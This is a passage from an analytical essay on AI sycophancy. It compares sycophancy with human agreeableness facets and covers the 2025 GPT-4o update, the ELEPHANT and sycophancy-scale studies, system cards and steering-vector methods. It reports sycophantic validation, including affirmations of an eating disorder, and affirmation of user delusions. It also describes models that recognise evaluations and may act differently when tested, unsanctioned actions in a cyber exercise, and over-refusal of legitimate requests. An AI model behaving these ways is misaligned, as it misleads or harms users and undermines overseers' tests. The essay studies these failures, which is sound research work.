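If so, developers may be able to change the association. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees, and dismissive characters had another. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. Stories about people who are frank and kind might teach frankness without the coldness. (*Story Imprinting* notes that its results may conflict with persona selection, since the stories contained no AI characters.)

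A suitable test is to give the assistant the meal-delivery plan from a user who mentions in passing that their savings are in it. Raters would score whether the assistant points out that the plan loses money on every order and whether it addresses the savings. They should score friendly wording separately so that they don't mistake it for care. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models towards roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which reduced sycophancy without introducing errors on 16 facts. This result is encouraging about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a model in the Skeptic role would show concern for the user's savings.

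### Prediction 3: lowering agreeableness as a whole brings hostility

Kajonius and Johnson's loadings suggest that making an assistant less agreeable in general is a poor way to reduce sycophancy. Lowering agreeableness by one standard deviation should lower altruism by 0.91 standard deviations but cooperation by only 0.64. The assistant would lose more kindness than pliability, and an accompanying fall in morality could make insincere flattery more common.

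On the local reading, the assistant would simply agree less. Researchers could train one assistant to be less agreeable and another to be franker, adjust the training until both are equally sycophantic, and then count each one's insults, cruel remarks and indifferent responses to users in distress. Without that adjustment, one assistant might look worse only because its training was stronger.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the directions for evil and impolite behaviour developed in parallel during pretraining, while the sycophantic direction stayed close to where it started. This hints that cruelty and rudeness belong together and that sycophancy is somewhat separate. If so, lowering agreeableness as a whole to reduce sycophancy would change more than necessary. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found that raising agreeableness as a whole improved prosocial behaviour but slightly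 impaired performance on tasks that call for self-direction.

### Prediction 4: weakening politeness may also weaken rule-keeping

Politeness was associated with rule-based moral judgement in Smillie and colleagues' student sample, with a coefficient of 0.26. An assistant that became one standard deviation less polite should therefore follow rules about a quarter of a standard deviation less strictly. Developers who make an assistant less deferential to stop it from grovelling might also reduce its respect for rules.

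The rival prediction is that refusals survive because separate training examples produce them. Researchers could train away the deferential manner while keeping the content of the answers the same, then check whether the assistant still follows rules that can be broken without a visible victim, such as keeping a confidence or a promise. Requests to injure someone would be a weaker test, because the assistant could refuse them out of compassion even if its respect for rules had weakened.

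The test would need about 700 requests for each version of the assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rule-keeping from 90% to 85%. A test with only a few dozen would probably miss it.

### Prediction 5: a deferential assistant is most at risk when an authority asks for harm

On the game show, the more agreeable contestants tended to give stronger shocks when the host told them to go on. An assistant's closest equivalent to the host is the system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer or the business that deploys it. A deferential assistant might refuse to help a user injure a rival but agree if told in the system prompt that the company has approved it.

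Refusal might instead depend only on the request, not on who makes it. Or the assistant might defer to whoever is speaking, as a people-pleaser would, in which case an insistent user would be as dangerous as the company.

Researchers could put the same harmful requests to a deferential version and an ordinary version of one model, sometimes with only the user asking and sometimes with the system prompt's approval. The quantity to measure is

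(deferential with authority − deferential with user) − (ordinary with authority − ordinary with user)

where each term is the share of requests that succeed. The prediction is that the result is above zero. Subtracting the ordinary model's difference is essential because authority has a strong effect on models anyway. Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen3-4B accepted none of their harmful requests without a system prompt, but 76.1% when a system prompt told it to accept them.

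Requests written in ordinary users' language would also make the test fairer. Baek and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model may behave in the way it predicts researchers want, and their sycophantic models tended to be better at recognising researchers' prose.

### Correlations across people and a single model

One objection is that traits that correlate across people may not change together within one person or one model. For example, a timid person could learn to argue back without becoming crueller.

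The reply to this objection is that persona selection does not require the clerk to change. If training replaces the clerk with a different character, we need to compare characters, and a correlation across characters is the right kind of statistic for that. The objection then counts against critics of the local reading only if they assume selection without testing it. The half-standard-deviation test would show whether training changed the clerk or replaced the clerk with a different character.

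This reply has limits, because the assistant may not be any one kind of person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a view in which later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. An assistant formed this way could combine traits that rarely occur together in people. Its character may also be unstable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a model can drift away from its default persona in some natural conversations.

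The agreeableness facets could also be the wrong ones to use. In preliminary results from *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), the sycophancy direction in small models was closest to extraversion, with a notable link to Honesty-Humility. If larger models show the same pattern, sycophancy would have different side effects from the ones agreeableness predicts.

### No approval to lose

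People who please others usually have something at stake, such as a friendship, a job or a peaceful evening. An assistant has none of these, so it might seem to lack the human motive for people-pleasing.

One answer is that training can take the place of a desire for approval. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that human raters favour agreeable answers over truthful ones, so training on their ratings can reinforce agreeable answers even if the assistant doesn't want approval. But this explanation of flattery is also simpler, because it doesn't require the assistant to have a personality.

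A better answer is that a model can reproduce the behaviour of characters who had something to lose. If it has learned from novels that a nervous junior employee agrees with the boss, it can write that employee's lines without having a job to lose. On this account, the character's motive still affects the assistant's behaviour, because it determines which other habits the assistant picks up along with the agreement.

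Marks and colleagues describe a possibility that would undermine both answers. Training an assistant to keep users engaged could produce a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. None of the personas would need to have a sycophantic character. The same assistant might praise one user's meal-delivery plan effusively and harshly criticize another's, depending on which response kept each user talking. Its scores on compliance and straightforwardness would then vary from user to user, and correlations between human traits would be little help in predicting them.

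## Observations of deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally tested whether rewarding approval makes an assistant sycophantic. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the new version within days. OpenAI had made other changes too, so the effect of the ratings is hard to isolate, but the company documented the episode unusually well.

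### The GPT-4o update

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined the new ratings signal with other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

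As well as flattering people, the new version of ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI had finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, when some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

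Most of OpenAI's pre-launch checks looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users trying to do direct harm, and the update presumably passed them, since it launched. That makes it a fair example of a sycophantic but harmless assistant, though only in a narrow sense of "harmless", given its affirmations about hunger. OpenAI published no refusal rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether refusals stayed the same.

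The cause has not been firmly established. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it blamed the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

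### Advice from models and from people

GPT-4o was already more validating than human advisers before this update became notorious. In *Social Sycophancy*, the first version of the ELEPHANT study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered. They checked GPT-4o's labels against those of three human annotators, then used it to label each answer for four behaviours. "Indirect action" means suggesting only ways to cope or think differently when the situation may call for firmer action, such as leaving a bad relationship. "Accepting the framing" means going along with the assumptions in the question.

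| Behaviour | Human answers | Model answers | More common in answers that raters preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 22% | 76% | Yes |
| Indirect language | 20% | 87% | Yes |
| Indirect action | 17% | 53% | No clear difference |
| Accepting the framing | 60% | 90% | No clear difference |

Validation resembles compassion, hedged language resembles politeness, and accepting the user's framing is closer to compliance. The models did all three more than people did, but a model that ranked high on one did not always rank high on the others. Two Mistral models validated users least but were among the most sycophantic overall. The human answers are also an imperfect baseline, since a close friend would probably validate more than a stranger on the internet does.

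To test moral judgements, Cheng and colleagues used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. A human replied that people are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable. When the models were limited to a one-word verdict, they cleared 44% of the posters whom the top comment had blamed.

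The models also blamed 25% of the posters whom the top comment had cleared, and a low sycophancy score can come from this kind of harshness as well as from good judgement. Gemini 1.5 Flash looked the least sycophantic because it cleared only 18% of the guilty, but it also condemned 47% of the innocent. GPT-4o cleared 52% of the guilty and condemned 5% of the innocent, and it was right slightly more often overall (72% against 68%).

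Asking for frankness can have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues added a line to the prompt requesting direct advice, even if critical. One of Meta's Llama models then cleared 8% of the guilty instead of 34%, but it condemned 77% of the innocent instead of 38%, and its accuracy fell. GPT-4o did better with the same line, clearing 41% of the guilty and condemning 10% of the innocent. A developer who measured only the share of the guilty who were cleared would have preferred the Llama result.

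All eight models are now old, and Cheng and colleagues tested at least some of them through the API rather than in the chat products. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two routes on ELEPHANT and finds that they differ. It also uses a newer part of the benchmark that presents the same conflict once from each side. This reduces the reliance on Reddit's verdict, because a model whose answers put both parties in the right is clearly following the narrator.

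### What readers see in a sycophantic chatbot

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a questionnaire for rating chatbots in the way that psychologists build one for people. In three studies, a total of 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on statements about its behaviour. Starting from 30 statements, the researchers kept eight, which formed three factors:

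- Uncritical agreement: supporting the user's view without questioning it.
- Obsequiousness: flattering excessively and seeming eager to please.
- Excitement: showing enthusiasm for the conversation.

Participants also rated the chatbot's empathy, personality and trustworthiness. The table gives the correlations from the second and third studies.

| Factor | Empathy | Agreeableness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
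| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.48, 0.32 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.29, 0.04 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.25 |

Readers did not see the grovelling chatbots as more empathetic, and they trusted them less. But they did see more empathy in chatbots that agreed uncritically. Readers therefore associated warmth with uncritical agreement but not with flattery, which is roughly what we would expect from the human facets if agreement is a soft-hearted habit and flattery is a manipulative one. However, these are only impressions of warmth, and a chatbot that never questions a user may seem kinder whatever produced its answers.

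Agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61 and 0.49, but much of this comes from the study design. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user, which raised or lowered both scores together. If the two groups are equal in size and their average scores differ by d₁ on one factor and d₂ on the other, the instructions add d₁d₂/4 to the covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their means). Removing this effect, using the averages and spreads that Rehani and colleagues published, leaves correlations of about 0.22 and 0.27. Some of the remaining correlation may arise because readers who disliked a chatbot rated it badly on everything.

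The scale also cannot show whether a chatbot's praise is insincere. Rehani and colleagues dropped their statements about sincerity, which caused problems in the analysis and did not relate consistently to the other statements. Someone who flatters to win favours and someone who thinks well of everybody could get the same score.

Using models as judges, as the ELEPHANT study did, may make sycophancy look more like a single trait than people find it to be. In the second study, human readers saw a much larger difference between the two kinds of chatbot in agreement (2.17 standard deviations) than in excitement (0.46). Three language models rating a larger set of the conversations found very large differences in both, of at least 4.12 and 3.56. Model judges rate more consistently than a crowd of strangers, which enlarges every difference, but that does not explain why the difference in excitement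 was nearly as large as the one in agreement. The models may have classified a chatbot as sycophantic and then rated it higher on everything.

### Sycophancy and refusals from release to release

Developers' system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and safety, allow a rough check on whether sycophancy and harmful compliance rise and fall together. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model is markedly less sycophantic and markedly more resistant to misuse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. It also refused malicious requests much more reliably in tests of cybersecurity-related coding, though it refused more legitimate ones too. Anthropic qualifies the sycophancy result with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that Sonnet 5 sometimes discourages users where Sonnet 4.6 would have flattered them.

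In one contrary result, Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic towards users but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. If sycophancy were simply deference, a less sycophantic model should have been harder for an authority to misdirect. Anthropic calls the regression minor, and it appeared in a single release, so it is only weak evidence against the prediction about authority. It is still a reason to measure deference to users and deference to operators separately.

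Other cards are less informative because the models already refuse nearly all obviously harmful requests, so a large change in sycophancy could not improve refusal rates much, even if the two are connected. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on harmlessness, with high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests and few refusals of innocent ones.

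Even a long run of system cards would be hard to interpret. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between changes in sycophancy and changes in refusals with 80% probability would take about 29 independent releases, and successive versions of Claude are not independent. Developers usually work on both problems between releases, so both could improve together even if they have nothing in common inside the model. Developers also withhold models that fail their tests. If an assistant must do well on both before its release, the public never sees most of the combinations of results that would show how the two are related.

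The models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators looked for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity. They judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The author reasonably objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changes behaviour or in which direction. If sycophancy appears to fall between two releases, part of the reason could be that the newer model is better at recognising sycophancy tests.

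### An explanation without personality

The main alternative to the personality account is that developers train agreeableness and refusals with different data and rewards. An assistant would then need no particular personality to flatter a user in one answer and refuse to help injure someone in the next.

People whose ratings are used to train assistants have different interests, so even honest raters can reward different behavior. A user who rates the reply to their own business plan is the person being flattered and will tend to reward warmth. A worker whose job is to lure a model into harmful answers is looking for faults and will tend to reward refusal.

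A simple calculation shows how one change could then affect flattery alone. Let w be the weight on users' ratings and 1 − w the weight on the main reward signal. Suppose that the main signal scores the better answer m points above the worse one, while users' ratings favour the worse one by u points. Training favours the better answer as long as

(1 − w)m > wu, or equivalently w < m/(m + u)

Suppose m = 2 and u = 3 for the meal-delivery plan. The honest answer then scores higher only while w is below 0.40. For the request to injure a rival, the main signal favours refusal much more strongly, say m = 10, while the disappointed user still favours the worse answer by 3. Refusal then scores higher until w reaches 0.77. If w rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the assistant would therefore start to flatter the user about the plan but still refuse to help injure the rival. These numbers are invented, but the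 GPT-4o episode could have worked this way.

The idea that raters reward agreement dates back to at least 2023, when Sharma and colleagues argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that training on human preferences encourages sycophancy because people often favour answers that match their own views. Cheng and colleagues then examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets of the kind developers use for training. The preferred answers contained more validation and indirect language than the others, but did not differ detectably in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing. Models showed more of all four behaviours than people did. Together with the small margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, this suggests that raters' preference for agreement is real but only part of the cause of sycophancy.

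Refusals can also come from outside the model, which makes them an unreliable sign of its character. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable could therefore block a request that Mythos accepts without being any less agreeable. Similarly, Anthropic dealt with most of the child-safety problems it found in Mythos 5 by changing the system prompt of its chat product, and left changes to training for later models.

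Separate training is the simpler explanation, and it accounts for nearly everything observed in products so far. It is less able to explain side effects. If rewards shape each behaviour separately, training a model on bad car-maintenance advice should not lead it to recommend robbing a bank, but Wang and colleagues found that it did. The two explanations are partly compatible, since separate rewards could push one character in several directions. Under both, GPT-4o should flatter more after the update. They differ on whether it should also have become less sincere or less caring in ways that no user had rewarded, which OpenAI did not report measuring.

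### Long conversations and long tasks

Most of these tests involve a single question, but people often talk to an assistant for an hour. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) simulated users who described delusional beliefs over many turns, mostly to Claude Haiku 5.5. In conversation, the model affirmed claims that it criticised correctly when given them in isolation. Telling it to be honest produced open disagreement, but the models tested began affirming the claims again within a few turns.

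A person who did this would seem to be keeping the peace, then returning to their real opinion once the pressure was off. The other human motives fit less well. If the motive were pity, removing the emotional content from the user's messages should have weakened the behavior, but it made no clear difference. Claiming seniority made no clear difference either, which is slight evidence against deference to status. These were small tests on one model. Luthra's own guess, also untested, is that the model is following the pattern of its earlier validating replies. If so, the habit might be closer to consistency than to any kind of agreeableness.

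Long tasks raise a more serious problem for the word "harmless". In a refusal test, the harmful aim is in the request. An assistant working alone for hours on an innocent task may find a harmful way to do it, with no harmful request to refuse. In nine of 43 runs of one cybersecurity exercise, with its usual cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 report and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both examine this case.

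Conscientiousness may be a more relevant human trait here than agreeableness, as it may have been in the game-show experiment. An assistant running the meal-delivery business could refuse to help injure the rival's owner but still post fake reviews of the rival's food because it was told to win customers.

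## Measurements of personality in language models

Geng and colleagues' map of fictional characters showed that a language model can reproduce the way people think traits fit together, but a model that does this may not behave accordingly itself. Questionnaires are a poor measure of how a model behaves, and its choices in concrete situations are a better one. Studies of models' internal activity show that sycophancy divides into parts, but so far those parts match the human facets only loosely.

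### Questionnaires and desirable answers

The obvious way to measure a model's personality is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and other researchers did this with a 100-question survey of the Big Five, as Salecha and Eichstaedt explain in the Stanford HAI interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025). Sometimes they asked a single question and then cleared the model's memory, and other times they asked 20 at a time or all 100 together.

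After about five questions in a batch, the models began to describe themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. Salecha compares the change to talking to an average person who is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. When the researchers told a model at the start that it was taking a personality test, the change appeared immediately. Shuffling or rewording the questions did not affect the change, and reversing them so that a higher score was worse reduced it only slightly.

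People also try to look good on questionnaires, but Eichstaedt says the effect in people is never this large. A model that answers this way will probably describe itself as both kind and sincere, whatever it tells the owner of the meal-delivery business. Its straightforwardness score would be the least trustworthy, because claiming to be sincere is the desirable answer.

### Human factors in models' answers

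Desirable answering also makes it hard to tell whether models have the same facets as humans. If some prompts or models produce more of it than others, scores on all the admirable traits will rise and fall together, and a factor analysis will find one large factor for desirable answering. If all the models give nearly the same admirable answers, scores will vary too little to reveal any structure.

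Sühr and colleagues challenged the use of human personality tests on models in 2023. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, cite that work and a 2025 study by Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, which found that scales such as HEXACO often fail to reproduce their human factors in models. Peereboom and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers assign items to factors beforehand and a computer searches for the loadings. The search did not converge on an answer. This casts doubt on the claim that models share the human structure, but it does not establish that they have a different one, since near-identical answers can also make the search fail.

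Other methods give conflicting results. According to Liu and colleagues, Müller and Sütterlin had raters describe models with trait adjectives after interview-like conversations, and found five factors that were not the human Big Five. Suh and colleagues did find something like the Big Five, but they analyzed the probabilities that a model assigns to trait adjectives. Liu and colleagues reasonably compare the second method to studying someone's vocabulary. A model may have learned that "kind" and "generous" often describe the same person, but this doesn't necessarily determine how it treats a user.

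Agreeableness may be especially hard to recover from words. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, used word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. He looked for a direction in these numbers that would predict how strongly each questionnaire item was associated with its trait. He found a statistically significant direction for four of the Big Five, but not for agreeableness (p = 0.27). He attributes this to the agreeableness items mixing warmth with references to other people's suffering. With only 60 items per trait, the test could easily have missed a real pattern. Still, the result is a reason to be suspicious of any single "agreeableness direction", which may depend heavily on the sentences researchers used to find it.

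### Self-reports that do not predict behaviour

Even if a model's questionnaire answers had the right structure, they would be useful only if they predicted its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first gave questionnaires to six small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training, the models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their trait scores were also more closely related to self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of a goal.

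In the trained models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism. Han and colleagues regard these relations as largely human-like, but a tendency to give socially desirable answers would also produce them. The relation with extraversion was the strongest of the five, although studies of people have found mixed evidence for it.

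The researchers then compared the self-reports of 12 trained models with their performance on five behavioural tasks. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from human research, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. The largest Qwen model matched the expected direction 82% of the time and was the only one reliably above chance. The models date from 2025 or earlier and none was a reasoning model, so newer ones might do better.

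To measure sycophancy, Han and colleagues asked each model to answer a moral dilemma with "yes" or "no", then asked again with a user saying that the opposite choice was more ethical. They counted a model as sycophantic if it switched its answer. Across all the models, self-reported agreeableness did not predict switching. But higher self-reported agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy among the six small models (a coefficient of −10.46) and more among the six large ones (6.61), and both associations were statistically significant.

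Han and colleagues expected agreeable people to be more sycophantic, but the study they cite for this is about how well people infer one another's mental states. In conformity experiments on people, agreeableness did not predict who went along with a wrong majority about the length of a line, which makes it less clear what to expect. We therefore can't conclude that the large models are human-like and the small ones aren't.

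The task is also an imperfect test of sycophancy. The dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, so deferring to the user is not clearly a mistake. A model that answers evenly balanced dilemmas almost at random will also change its answer often, even if the user's opinion has no effect on it. Repeating the question without the opinion would show how often this happens.

(Telling a model to be agreeable changes its questionnaire answers much more reliably than it changes this kind of switching.)

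### Choices in 3,200 situations

Liu and colleagues gave models situations, each with two reasonable ways to handle it, instead of asking them to describe themselves. They used 160 situations for each of 20 behavioural patterns, including yielding, obedience, sincerity, fairness and modesty. They split the situations equally among four requests: to say what the model itself would do, to give everyday advice, to explain how to approach a task, and to carry out the task.

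They took three of the patterns from a questionnaire by the psychologist Gudjonsson on compliance under interrogation. One of its items is about going along with people despite knowing that they are wrong, which describes a model changing its 6 to a 5 better than "Love a good fight" does. Together with sincerity, these patterns separate several motives that would look the same in a transcript:

| Pattern | Why the person goes along | Opposite choice |
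|---|---|---|
| Yielding | To end the discomfort of being pressed | Acting on one's own judgement |
| Obedience | Because an instruction or role calls for it | Acting on one's own judgement |
| Social acceptance | To keep other people's approval | Acting on one's own judgement |
| Low sincerity | To gain an advantage by flattery or pretence | Saying what one really thinks |

Yielding corresponds to the human motive of keeping the peace, and social acceptance is close to people-pleasing. But none of the 20 patterns measures altruism or compassion, so the study cannot test whether models that yield more are also kinder.

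The researchers gave the same models the 137 original questionnaire items as well. They converted both kinds of result to a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated

gap = |percentage of choices showing the pattern − questionnaire score|

for each model and pattern. The average gap was 22.7 points, and a fifth of the gaps were at least 40 points. The largest was for acting rashly when upset, at 47.5 points. Models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices were, which is not what one would expect if they only ever tried to look good.

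The gap of 22.7 points does not by itself discredit the questionnaire, because the two scales do not mean the same thing. Someone who moderately agrees with "I give in easily" might consistently score 75 on the questionnaire and yield in 50% of situations. If every model had this 25-point difference, the questionnaire would still rank the models perfectly. Human self-reports are also weak predictors of behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite research that puts the correlation between roughly 0 and 0.20 in several areas, including self-control and attitudes to risk. The desirable answering and unreliable associations that Han and colleagues found are stronger evidence against questionnaires.

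The choices themselves were consistent. The researchers randomly divided the situations for each pattern in half and correlated a model's 20 scores from one half with its 20 scores from the other. The average correlation was 0.93. It fell to 0.76 when they compared different kinds of request, and to 0.63 when they compared what a model said it would do itself with how it handled tasks. Asking an assistant how it would behave at a dinner party is therefore a weaker guide to whether it will flatter a user about a business plan than testing it on business plans.

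These correlations show that each model has a recognisable profile, but they do not show that the patterns go together as they do in people. Testing that would mean checking whether the models that yield more are also more sincere, and nine models are too few. A correlation of 0.50 across nine models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, which is compatible with the correlation found in people, a stronger one, or none.

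The situations also do not closely resemble a conversation with a stubborn user. In one, a relative begs for help moving furniture on a Saturday the model supposedly has off. Agreeing to help can be kind, but agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 helps nobody.

### How a steering vector works

Researchers can also look for traits inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space, so the difference between two lists is a direction.

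To find a direction for flattery, for example, researchers collect the activations h from one layer while the model processes flattering answers, and again while it processes plain ones. They then subtract the averages:

v = average h for flattering answers − average h for plain answers

This difference, v, is the steering vector. To use it, they add a multiple of it to the model's activations as it writes:

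new h = h + αv

A positive α should make the model flatter more, and a negative α less. If the average activations were (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for plain ones, v would be (2, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 would then move an activation of (1, 4) to (2, 4). The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two sets of examples share but keeps every average difference between them, including differences unrelated to flattery. If the flattering answers are also longer and contain more exclamation marks, v will partly be a direction for long, excited answers.

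### The same choice for a different reason

Liu and colleagues encountered this problem. For each situation, they had written an action and a private reason for it, so they could calculate one steering vector from the model's activations on the actions and another from its activations on the reasons. The two vectors were less similar than one might expect, and either could change the model's choice.

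Steering worked well with vectors calculated from the reasons. Without steering, the models chose the target option 21.3% of the time, averaged over seven models and all 20 patterns. Steering towards that option raised this average to 82.7%, and steering away lowered it to 9.6%. Vectors from situations about the model's own behaviour also worked when the model was giving advice or carrying out tasks.

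Vectors calculated from the actions often captured other traits too, which the researchers call trait drift. They report that yielding drifted into obedience or people-pleasing, and low sincerity into generic warmth or approval-seeking. Flattering answers are also warm, so a vector calculated from the answer alone can capture the warmth but miss the wish to gain something by flattering.

In one example, a student needs a recommendation letter from a professor, who has just shown the student a weak draft of a paper. Steered towards low sincerity with the reason-based vector, Llama-3.1-8B praised the draft and explained that it was doing so to get the letter. With the action-based vector, it said it would give honest feedback, then called the professor a genius and the paper the most brilliant thing it had ever read. This second answer kept the flattery but not the motive, and it contradicted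 the model's stated choice to be honest. A test that recorded only that choice would have scored the answer as sincere.

The published example for yielding is less convincing. With the reason-based vector, the model gave in to the relative with the furniture and admitted that the pressure had worked, but with the action-based vector it declined. This shows that the action-based vector failed to produce yielding in that case, but it doesn't illustrate people-pleasing. Liu and colleagues give examples of drift but no rates, so it is unclear how often each kind occurs.

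A developer may want to remove one sycophantic motive by subtracting its vector. If a vector labelled "yielding" actually represents people-pleasing or general warmth, subtracting it could make the assistant colder without helping it hold its ground when a user insists.

### Side effects on other patterns

If a model had the human facets, steering it to yield more should make it somewhat more sincere, because compliance and straightforwardness are positively correlated in people. Liu and colleagues do not specifically report how steering a model to yield affected its sincerity or fairness. For Llama-3.1-8B, they do report how the vectors relate to one another and what happened when they applied vectors to patterns other than the ones they were meant for.

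They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in u and v, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. The median absolute similarity across the 190 pairs of patterns was 0.13. Fairness and greed avoidance, which belong to the same HEXACO trait, had a similarity of only 0.02. Flattering for gain and seeking approval, which come from different questionnaires, had a similarity of 0.54, higher than any pair within either questionnaire. Both involve adjusting what one says to win someone's regard, so the model's patterns seem to reflect how these behaviours work, even where psychologists classify them separately.

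Some of the separation between patterns may come from the way the researchers built them. They had another model write the situations and instructed it to exclude neighbouring motives. The instructions for yielding, for instance, ruled out obedience and eagerness to please. These examples are good for testing whether a model can distinguish the motives, but they can't show how often the motives occur together in ordinary conversations.

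The researchers then applied each pattern's vector to situations designed for three other patterns. The table gives the average difference in choices between the two steering directions.

| Vector applied | Difference in choices |
|---|---|
| The pattern's own vector | 77.9 points |
| The most similar other vector | 63.0 points |
| A vector of middling similarity | 28.0 points |
| A vector almost at right angles | 42.8 points |
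| A random direction | 9.1 points |

Steering with a pattern's vector changed choices only about twice as much as steering with vectors almost at right angles to it. Steering a model's tendency to yield could therefore also affect its sincerity or fairness, even if the vectors for these patterns were almost at right angles to each other.

The side effects might also be the opposite of those in people. Each vector pointed towards the option that Liu and colleagues call risky, such as giving in, flattering for gain or taking an unfair advantage. Steering towards one risky option usually made the others more common. If yielding follows this pattern, steering a model to yield more would make it less sincere. Steering it to yield less should then make it more sincere, which would help developers.

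One possible explanation is that these vectors partly move a model away from its usual manner as an assistant. Without steering, the models chose the risky option only about a fifth of the time, so anything that weakened their usual caution could make that choice more common. Random directions had little effect, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction is not enough. It would help to test how a vector for an unusual but harmless trait, such as a love of puns, affects the same choices.

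As with the professor, the choices don't show everything. Llama also had to decide whether to leave a collection of recipes scattered or put them in order. A vector for disorganisation and an almost perpendicular vector for thrill-seeking both made it leave them scattered, but it wrote that sorting them would be too much structure under the first vector and described hunting for a recipe as a rush of adrenaline under the second.

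### Sycophancy, extraversion and Honesty-Humility

*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* examines which personality trait is closest to sycophancy. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of contrasting examples for each of the six HEXACO traits and another 200 for sycophancy. They calculated a steering vector from each set in four small models, the largest with about three billion parameters, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity.

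They found links to extraversion and Honesty-Humility, but little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. Extraversion came closest, which is awkward for the agreeableness account, particularly because HEXACO agreeableness includes flexibility and gentleness.

The link to Honesty-Humility is even stranger. People low on this trait flatter for gain, so its vector should point away from sycophancy. But the researchers suggest that modesty amplifies sycophancy, which implies that the Honesty-Humility and sycophancy vectors pointed partly the same way. A modest person might defer to others because they doubt their own judgement, in which case the vector would reflect self-doubt more than flattery. The researchers' theory also allows low modesty to contribute to sycophancy, since one of the kinds they propose combines it with high social self-esteem and patience.

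Cosine similarity is weak evidence for any of this, because a shared writing style can make two unrelated traits look alike. Suppose the sycophancy vector is t + s and the extraversion vector is t + e, where t is an enthusiastic tone and s and e are what is distinctive about each trait. Suppose also that t, s and e are at right angles and have length 1. Then

(t + s) · (t + e) = t · t = 1

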